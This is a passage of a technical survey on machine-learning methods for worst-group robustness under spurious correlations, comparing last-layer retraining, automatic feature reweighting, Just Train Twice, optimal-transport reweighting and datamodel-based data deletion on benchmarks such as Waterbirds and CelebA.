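where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. For a single feature, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them and by the number of classes. It goes to zero as the classes collapse. An exact calculation for BERT on CivilComments would need 425 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it from random vectors using less than four megabytes.

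The measure did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed fairly constant, within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data. The features learned with ERM had not collapsed, so there was no collapse for the held-out set to undo.

The evidence also goes against the second half of the hypothesis. Refitted last layers were still some way from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. This is expected in theory, because the worst-case distance shrinks only in proportion to $\log\log t / \log t$ after $t$ steps. Increasing the number of steps from ten thousand to a hundred million reduces that quantity by about a third. The smallest margin in each group was also a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.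 This correlational evidence is weaker, because it rests on three random seeds and the margin calculation leaves out misclassified examples.

### Varying the balance of both stages

To test whether balance explained the gains after all, Hill and colleagues controlled the group ratio, which is the number of examples in a class that break the pattern (the minority) divided by the number that follow it (the majority). They set the ratio separately in the training and held-out sets, to 0.05 (one minority example for every twenty majority examples), 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 (equal numbers). They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage fixed. The ERM models used for comparison trained on both sets together, so they had as much data as the two-stage models.

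Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when the held-out ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained by ERM at that ratio, most closely on CivilComments. Across the ratios, the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of the two procedures averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA and about 0.8 on MultiNLI.

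The result also held at the benchmarks' ordinary group ratios. When the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set and no class balancing was used, refitting the last layer either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's.

What remains is to explain the 2023 results. Class balancing can bring the groups closer to balance as a side effect, and the size of the effect follows from the group counts in the validation sets, which LaBonte and colleagues used as held-out data for their main comparison. The second column below gives the share of draws that go to the smallest group once the classes are equal. The others give worst-group accuracy, with DFR as they implemented it:

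| Benchmark | Smallest group's share of draws | Class-balanced ERM | Class-balanced retraining | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.0% | 81.9 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 61.4 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | 3.0% | 67.2 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 69.2 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and class-balanced retraining is the same as DFR. CivilComments also comes fairly close to group balance. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the smallest group remains rare after class balancing, and these are the two benchmarks where class-balanced retraining falls well short of DFR.

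The choice of baseline explains the rest of the apparent gain from last-layer retraining. The 2023 comparison used class reweighting for ERM, whose performance collapses on CelebA and CivilComments in long training runs, and refitting the last layer repaired some of that damage. Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining could raise a badly balanced model to the level of the best class-balanced ERM. In three combinations of balancing methods, on CelebA and CivilComments, it exceeded every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. They suspect that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter in those cases, but they have not shown how.

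### How automatic feature reweighting balances groups implicitly

Balance can also come from the model's own errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, divide the training set at random, train a network by ERM on 80% of it and refit the last layer on the other 20%. In the refit, each example's loss counts in proportion to how badly the first model did on it. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct class of example $i$, the weight is

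$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$ and $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how strongly errors count. A second term in the objective, $\lambda\|\phi - \hat\phi\|^2$, keeps the new last-layer weights $\phi$ near the old ones $\hat\phi$, so that the majority groups do not lose too much accuracy. The method is called automatic feature reweighting (AFR).

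The formula contains no group labels, but a model that relies on the background gives the correct class a low probability for exactly those held-out birds whose background is misleading. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land and 211 on water. With $\gamma = 4.4$, if the model gives the correct class a probability 0.67 lower for a waterbird on land than for one on water, the photograph on land counts $e^{4.4 \times 0.67} \approx 19$ times as much. The 11 photographs on land then count as much as about 209 on water, so the two groups have nearly equal total weight. At this value of $\gamma$, Qiu and colleagues measured the four groups' shares of the total weight as 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, although the groups make up between 1% and 73% of the training set. At $\gamma = 0$ the model's errors no longer affect the weights, and only class balancing remains.

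Weighting examples by the probability the first model gives to their correct labels works only if that model performs worse on new exceptions to the spurious correlation than on other new examples. A network that has fitted all its training data gives a high probability to every correct label there, so the weights hardly differ. Computing the weights on a fifth of the data, held out from the first model's training, restores the difference.

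AFR reached 90.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, all within three points of DFR, and added an average of 6% to ERM's training time. On CelebA it reached 82.0%, about six points below DFR. The second-worst group in CelebA is 14 times as large as the worst group, blond men, so a $\gamma$ that gives blond men enough weight gives the larger group far too much. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. When they used true group labels on the same data, accuracy rose to 86%.

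AFR still uses group labels to tune $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, but it needs very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled photographs were enough for nearly the full gain, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. A later section covers other ways to infer which examples are exceptions.

### Why equal weights need not be best

DFR aims for exact balance, which may not be the best target. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the group ratio approached 1.0. They cite earlier work on weighting by influence functions, which found that the best weights for MultiNLI favour the majority groups.

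A shortage of data can call for a correction in the other direction. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse the refitting of a last layer when one class is rare. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rare class, $\pi_-$ the share of the common class, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The usual weight for a rare example is $\pi_-/\pi_+$, which gives both classes the same total weight. For features that follow a round Gaussian cloud in each class, with squared loss, they prove that the weight which makes the two error rates equal is

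$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

This weight also minimizes the error of the worse class, as long as adding weight to a class always lowers its own error and raises the other's. The second term disappears when data are plentiful ($\delta$ near 0) or the classes are equal in size. Otherwise, it adds weight to the rare class. One explanation is that the classifier fits the rare class's few, heavily weighted examples more closely than it will fit new ones, so their training loss underestimates the error on new examples.

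If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. The gain can be modest. When each class lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their equations give errors of 5.7% on the rare class and 4.1% on the common one with a weight of 4, and 5.5% on both with a weight of 7. Subsampling does much worse in this setting, with an error of 9.1% on both classes, because it leaves only 40% of the examples for the same number of features.

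In theory, reweighting has the advantage over subsampling when only the last layer is retrained, the reverse of what happens when training whole networks. A last layer with fewer features than examples usually can't fit them all, so the example weights keep their effect. But when Hill and colleagues refitted the last layer on CelebA, subsampling gave better results than either form of reweighting.

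Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-34 that predicted straight hair on CelebA, where 21% of people have it. To calculate $\delta$, they counted only the three directions that captured 99% of the variation in the features. With 1,000 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of 3.8, the same as the usual rule. With 20 images it gives 5.3, and that weight clearly reduced the error of the worse class. The 99% cutoff is a rule of thumb, and a different cutoff would change the weight. When $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, the rare class has a higher error than the common class at any weight.

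These results are for class weights. Stromberg and colleagues note that their framework also covers group weights, but they do not derive the best ones, so applying the formula to a group such as waterbirds on land would be an extrapolation.

### When the features lack the core information

Retraining the last layer cannot separate two images if the layers below compute the same features for both. If $h(x) = h(x')$, then $w\cdot h(x) + b = w\cdot h(x') + b$ for any weights $w$ and bias $b$. For example, if a network's features encode only the background, a gull and a sparrow over the same lake will get the same score, no matter how long the last layer is retrained or which held-out set is used.

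Kirichenko and colleagues tested something close to this case with artificial images. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The vehicle determined the label, but in one training set the digit always matched the label too. A small network trained from scratch on this set relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. The researchers then refitted its last layer on balanced images and did the same for a control network trained only on the digits. The control reached 61.4%, and the network trained on the full images did about as well, so its features carried no more information about vehicles than those of a network trained to read digits. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy.

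The same control casts doubt on one apparent success. With coats and dresses in the bottom half and a perfect correlation, refitting gave high accuracy, but the control also did well, at 92.1%. High accuracy after refitting therefore doesn't prove that ERM learned the core feature, because generic features can sometimes be good enough. With handwritten 7s and 9s, the network reached 99% and the control 92%, so the network had learned something about these digits even though the easier digit always predicted the label.

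DFR also fails on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining. From random starting weights, ERM reached 6.9% accuracy on the worst group and DFR raised it to 53.9%, hardly better than guessing. The dataset has fewer than 5,000 photographs, which is not enough to learn what birds look like. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

Between these extremes, a network may contain only part of the core information. Image networks, for example, often classify by texture where people would use shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. On images where shape and texture conflict, this raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training all the layers on the altered images gave a share of 81.4%.

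The information may also exist in earlier layers but be lost before the last. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) refitted a classifier on features selected from every layer and reported significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

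## Upweighting hard examples when group labels are missing

Automatic feature reweighting finds the exceptions to a spurious correlation through a trained model's own errors. Two years earlier, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, had used errors in a similar way to retrain a whole network. Their method, Just Train Twice (JTT), needs no group labels on the training examples:

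1. Train a network by ERM for a small number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect every training example that it gets wrong. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network on that set by ERM.

The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

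On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues settled on $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$. They reported these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but it improves much less on the carefully tuned ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues. In their experiments, JTT reached 85.6% on Waterbirds, 0.1 points above ERM. Over the four benchmarks, it averaged 0.6 points more than ERM and 2.1 points less than class reweighting, which takes about half as long to train.

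### What the error set contains

JTT works only if the first network has learned the shortcut but has not yet memorized the exceptions. A network trained too long fits every training example and leaves the error set empty, while the errors of one trained too briefly have little to do with the shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for $T$ = 40 to 60 epochs and fell with fewer or more.

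Liu and colleagues used the group labels that they had withheld from JTT to examine the errors. The error set on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of it. Their figures for the other groups are enough to work out roughly what the second network trained on:

| Group | Photographs | In the error set | Share of the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 13% |
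| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | about 49 | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 48% |

More than half of the error set are waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. The background matches the bird in 61% of the new training set, down from 95%, and waterbirds outnumber landbirds on both backgrounds, so the best guess is a waterbird on either one. Which particular photographs JTT repeats hardly seems to matter, since replacing each one with a random photograph from the same group gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%.

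On CivilComments, the first network's errors have little to do with the shortcut. For each of the dataset's eight identities, the error set contained about 96% or 97% of the toxic comments that mention it and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones. The network had evidently classified almost every comment as non-toxic, so JTT came close to upweighting the toxic class. This fits the results of Idrissi and colleagues, where JTT scored 67.8% on this benchmark and class reweighting scored 67.5%.

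JTT computes the error set once. When Liu and colleagues instead recomputed it from the second network's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10. CVaR DRO, an older method that reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, reached 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among the examples it upweighted fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues leave open why a fixed set works better.

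### Label noise

Wrong labels also produce errors. Suppose a random tenth of the Waterbirds labels are wrong and the first network classifies by background alone. Its errors would include about 216 correctly labelled exceptions and about 456 mislabelled ordinary photographs, so two-thirds of the error set would be labelling mistakes. Because the network predicts "landbird" for any bird on land, a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" counts as an error, just as a real waterbird on land does. Repeating the mislabelled photograph a hundred times trains the second network to give the wrong answer.

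*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) reports that 10% label noise was enough to impair methods of this kind on Waterbirds and CelebA. It proposes oversampling the examples on which the first network is most uncertain, regardless of their loss. When a correctly labelled waterbird appears on land, the bird and the background suggest different labels, so the network should be uncertain. When a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, the bird and the background both suggest "landbird", so the network confidently predicts that despite the wrong label. The paper proves that, for a linear model with binary features, wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the whole dataset, but no more common among the most uncertain examples. Ordinary networks need extra measures for the method to work, because they eventually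 memorize wrong labels and are often overconfident.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, published in October, do without a first network's errors altogether. Their method, POTER, compares the training examples with a reference set of validation examples from chosen groups. On Waterbirds the reference set contains only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when moving weight from training example $i$ to reference example $j$ costs

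$$C_{ij} = \begin{cases} \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x'_j)\|^2 & \text{if their labels agree,} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the features of an ImageNet-trained network that has never trained on the task. The solution gives each training example a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example carried more weight. Examples that resemble the reference set have a low $f_i$. The final weights are

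$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates them on fewer examples, and a single run of ERM with these weights completes the method. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is compared with waterbirds on land. It looks unlike them, so its weight is low. Without added noise, the average waterbird on land gets about 33 times the weight of the average landbird on land, and the share of the weight on photographs where the background matches the bird drops to about 64%, close to the figure for JTT.

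Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at random on Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy. KNN-RAD, an earlier method, corrects labels using those of similar examples, then retrains the last layer.

| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
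| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Label noise also hurts Group DRO, even though it uses the true group labels, because it too bases its weights on the loss. When noise affected 60% of the labels in the minority groups and none elsewhere, KNN-RAD dropped to 7.5% and POTER to 78.3%.

These results depend on a good validation set. POTER's reference set for Waterbirds has 599 photographs, all with group labels and clean class labels, while the training set has only 240 exceptions. The noise experiments also leave out an obvious competitor, DFR, which would refit the last layer directly on those clean validation photographs.

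### The group labels hidden in the tuning

JTT uses no group labels in training, but somebody has to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the weight decay and the stopping point. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a group label for every validation example. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by choosing the settings again, this time by average validation accuracy. The figures are worst-group test accuracies averaged over the four benchmarks:

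| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Without group labels in validation, JTT does worse than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had already found that tuning JTT by average accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. They found that tuning this way typically selects longer training and weaker weight decay, which are the conditions where example weights lose their effect. This probably also explains why group subsampling loses the least without these labels, since it hardly depends on regularization.

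The validation set can be small, within limits. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 photographs), JTT still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%, probably because only about seven waterbirds on land remained. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar failure with a different method on a version of CelebA, where the validation set had too few minority examples and the model selected with it generalized poorly as a result.

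Published comparisons can hide the need for group labels in model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* acknowledges that every method it compares, including those described as free of group labels, uses them to choose the final model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) instead tunes on estimated groups, although the tuning is then only as good as the estimates.

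*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) claims to need no group labels at any stage. The method starts from a network trained to convergence, when the loss is near zero on all training photographs and no longer distinguishes those that break the spurious correlation. It blurs each photograph and flags those whose predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of each minority group, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged photographs and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true groups as the four sets gave 85.8%.

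Of the 462 flagged photographs, only 169 belonged to a minority group. Based on the counts, the background still matches the bird in about 78% of the draws, which may explain the remaining gap. The evidence is also limited to one dataset, one random seed and one blur size, with no comparison with rival methods under the same conditions.

Kumar's explanation is that the network has memorized the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for them are fragile. But blurring removes fine detail, such as a bird's beak and feathers, and leaves the coarse colours of the background. The prediction for a waterbird on land might flip because only the background is still visible. In that case, choosing blur means assuming in advance which feature is spurious. In CelebA, where the core feature is hair colour, the same blur would leave that feature largely intact.

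The methods so far need group labels in these places:

| Method | On training examples | On validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling, group reweighting, group DRO | Yes | For tuning |
| DFR | No | For fitting the last layer |
| ERM | No | For tuning |
| Class balancing | No | For tuning, though worst-class accuracy can sometimes replace them |
| AFR | No | For tuning, and a few are enough |
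| JTT | No | For tuning |
| POTER | No | For building the reference set |
| Perturbation sensitivity | No | None, according to Kumar |

Labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling the training data, but Liu and colleagues point out that people still have to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups based on it. A later section covers goals that nobody foresaw.

### Two processes behind the same data

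Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no algorithm given only inputs and labels can remove this requirement in general. Their example has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label $Y$. The data come in equal amounts from two environments, such as two hospitals, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. The core feature determines the label, with some noise, in the same way in both environments. The spurious feature follows the label more closely in one environment than in the other.

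In process A, $X_1$ is the core feature. In process B, $X_2$ is. The table shows how often each feature equals the label:

| | A, environment 1 | A, environment 2 | B, environment 1 | B, environment 2 | Either process, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = Y$ | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| $X_2 = Y$ | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both processes, the two features' errors are independent once the environments are pooled. Both features therefore equal the label in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of the examples, only $X_1$ does in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The two processes produce the same pooled distribution, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish them. If the environments are recorded, the table is enough to tell the processes apart, because only the core feature agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment.

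JTT assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature. In this example, the most accurate rule predicts $Y = X_2$, so a first model that learns it gets the 15% of examples with $X_2 \neq Y$ wrong. If JTT includes each of those examples six times, $X_2$ matches the label in only 49% of the new training set, while $X_1$ still matches it in 75%. The second model then relies on $X_1$. That is the right correction under process A, but under process B it replaces the core feature with the spurious one.

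Lin and colleagues built both cases from handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset the digit's shape is the core feature and colour is spurious, and in the other the roles are swapped. At test time the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They did not test JTT, but they included two relatives. Learning from failure (LfF) upweights the examples that a deliberately biased model finds hard, and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an ERM model to guess the environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment, and it received the true environments. The test accuracies were:

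| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL looks like a clear improvement on ERM in the usual version of this benchmark, where shape is the core feature, but does far worse than ERM when the core and spurious features are swapped. A theorem generalizes this example by showing that any data distribution generated from core and spurious features in this way could also come from a process with different core features.

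JTT can still work despite the theorem, but its success depends on the first feature a network learns being the wrong one, which the training data cannot confirm. Waterbirds was built so that this is true.

Environments can also be inferred from information other than group labels. Lin and colleagues use an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place of each observation. Once the core features are known, $Z$ must add nothing to the prediction of the label, and for every spurious feature, there must be a way to split the data by $Z$ so that the feature's relationship to the label differs between the parts. They tested their method on CelebA with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature. ERM reached 47.6% in the worst test condition. With one other annotation as $Z$, their method did no better, but with seven, including age and eyeglasses, it reached 67.3%, compared with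 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender.

Choosing $Z$ takes some knowledge of how the data were generated. In a task that classifies land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, using location as $Z$ raised accuracy from ERM's 58.3% to 66.1%. Using climate variables gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to climate being informative about land cover, which violates the first condition.

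## Removing the training examples that cause the failures

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each training example helps or harms the model's performance on the groups where it does badly, then deletes the harmful examples and retrains the model. It selects examples by their effect on the model's predictions for other examples, whereas Just Train Twice selects them by the model's errors on the examples themselves. D3M needs group labels on a validation set but not on the training data.

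### Predicting a model's output from its training set

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is far too expensive to do for every example. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters and $f$ some quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test photograph. Removing a set $S$ from $n$ training examples changes $f$ by roughly

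$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ gives the direction in which the parameters can move once example $i$ is gone. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives the size of the move, which is larger where the training loss is flat, and $\nabla f$ converts the move into a change in $f$. The estimate for a set is simply the sum of the estimates for its members.

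A datamodel makes the same kind of prediction but learns it from real training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, giving each network a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image $z$, they recorded every network's margin. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from the set $D$ of training images included:

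$$\hat f_z(D) = \tau_0(z) + \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z).$$

A positive coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ means that including image $i$ makes the model more likely to classify $z$ correctly. The formula doesn't account for what the images contain or how they might interact, yet its predictions on new random halves correlated with the average margins at above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using the formula was enough to make the model misclassify the test image.

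At 17 seconds per network, those 300,000 runs would take one graphics processor about 1,400 hours, and larger networks would take far longer. Jain and colleagues therefore estimate the coefficients with TRAK, which uses the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. Its calculation closely resembles the influence formula.

### From coefficients to deletions

D3M then works as follows:

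1. Train a model by ERM and measure its average loss $\ell_g$ on each group $g$ in the validation set.
2. Estimate the coefficients, and average them over the validation examples in each group. The result, $\tau_i(g)$, is the estimated effect of training example $i$ on group $g$.
3. Combine these effects into a group alignment score for each training example,

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

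4. Delete every example with a negative score and train a new model by ERM.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two validation groups, waterbirds on water with a loss of 0.2 and waterbirds on land with a loss of 1.6. Since $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, the first group gets about 20% of the weight and the second about 80%. Four training photographs might then score as follows:

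| Training photograph | Effect on waterbirds on water | Effect on waterbirds on land | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, bird hardly visible | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.02 | Delete |
| Waterbird on water, bird large and clear | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.08 | Keep |
| Waterbird on land | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.33 | Keep |
| Landbird on land | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.22 | Delete |

The first score is $0.2 \times 0.30 - 0.8 \times 0.10 = -0.02$. According to the linear formula, deleting the two photographs raises the average margin for waterbirds on land by 0.40 and lowers it for waterbirds on water by the same amount. D3M still deletes them because the model does so much worse on waterbirds on land.

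With equal weights, the first photograph would score +0.10 and stay. D3M computes the weights only once, so it doesn't rescore borderline examples like this one as the gap between the groups closes. This may be why Jain and colleagues found that the rule deletes slightly more examples than is best.

### Accuracy and the number of deletions

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks built from CelebA. CelebA-Blond is the usual hair-colour task. In CelebA-Age, the model has to tell young people from old, and the training set contains too many young women and old men. Auto-D3M is a variant that works without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

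| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group reweighting | Both | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group subsampling | Both | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
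| Group DRO | Both | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M does best among the methods that use only validation labels, except on Waterbirds. DFR has an advantage there because it fits its last layer to the validation set, which contains more waterbirds on land than the training set.

Some of D3M's competitors look weak in this table. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 22 points lower than in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, and group DRO scored almost 15 points lower. Jain and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and took many settings from earlier papers, so the table probably overstates D3M's advantage. D3M's 87.2% on Waterbirds is less than two points above the carefully tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues.

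The case for deleting selectively is stronger on CelebA-Age, which has about 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples. Group subsampling has to discard 30,000 majority examples at random. D3M discarded about 10,000 examples and scored seven points higher on the worst group. It also raised the accuracy averaged over groups from 77.6% to 81.1%. Majority examples evidently differ in how much harm they do, and random deletion removes many useful ones.

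Many of the deleted photographs appear to have wrong labels. The lowest scores were mostly in combinations such as "young" with "gray hair", where the hair was sometimes platinum blond. Removing all photographs in the five worst combinations raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Part of D3M's gain may therefore come from removing mislabelled photographs, which is a practical advantage over JTT, since JTT would repeat them many times.

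### Finding the groups automatically

Auto-D3M assumes that the model's predictions on a failing group depend on different training examples from its other predictions. For each class, it makes a list of coefficients for each validation example and finds the direction in which these lists vary most. It splits the class along that direction, treats the worse-performing 35% as a group, and then applies D3M.

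On ImageNet, which had no group labels, this revealed recognizable patterns, such as photographs of tench (a fish) with and without a person. For red wolves, Auto-D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 22.6% to 39.3%, while using groups assigned by hand raised it to 52.4%. Overall ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. Each class has only 50 test images, so these gains are imprecise.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the problem has no general solution without group labels, which agrees with the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues. On MultiNLI, Auto-D3M ran without group labels, but Jain and colleagues had to know to look for negation when they inspected the directions and picked the one that separated pairs with negation from pairs without it.

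### How accurate the estimates are for large deletions

The influence formula estimates the effect of removing an example by calculating the effect of slightly reducing its weight and extrapolating linearly to complete removal. That is reasonable for one example among thousands, but D3M removed a fifth of CelebA-Age. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such large removals with logistic regression on five datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They formed up to 1,700 sets per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each set. In most sets, the examples shared a feature, belonged to one cluster or had a similar influence on some test example.

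The estimates ranked the sets well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. Their sizes were often far off, and usually too small. The simplest case is a set of $k$ identical copies of one example. When one copy goes, the others keep the model roughly where it was, but when all of them go, nothing does. For the effect on a test prediction, a more accurate approximation is

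$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1 - kh},$$

where $h$ is the share of the loss's curvature in the relevant direction that each copy supplies. If 100 copies together supply 80% of it, their removal has about five times the predicted effect.

The ranking can also fail. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets in which the influence estimate and the more accurate approximation had opposite signs for some subsets of the training data. They could not explain why real datasets behave much better, and left open whether neural networks do too. D3M depends on the signs of the scores as well as their order. However, its reported accuracies come from retrained models, so errors in the estimates may worsen its choice of which examples to delete but cannot inflate its results.

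Later estimators allow for interactions between examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a second-order term to the predicted change in the parameters. For logistic regression on synthetic data, its estimates stayed close to the true effect even with 60% of the data removed. The improvement was slight when the removed set was small.

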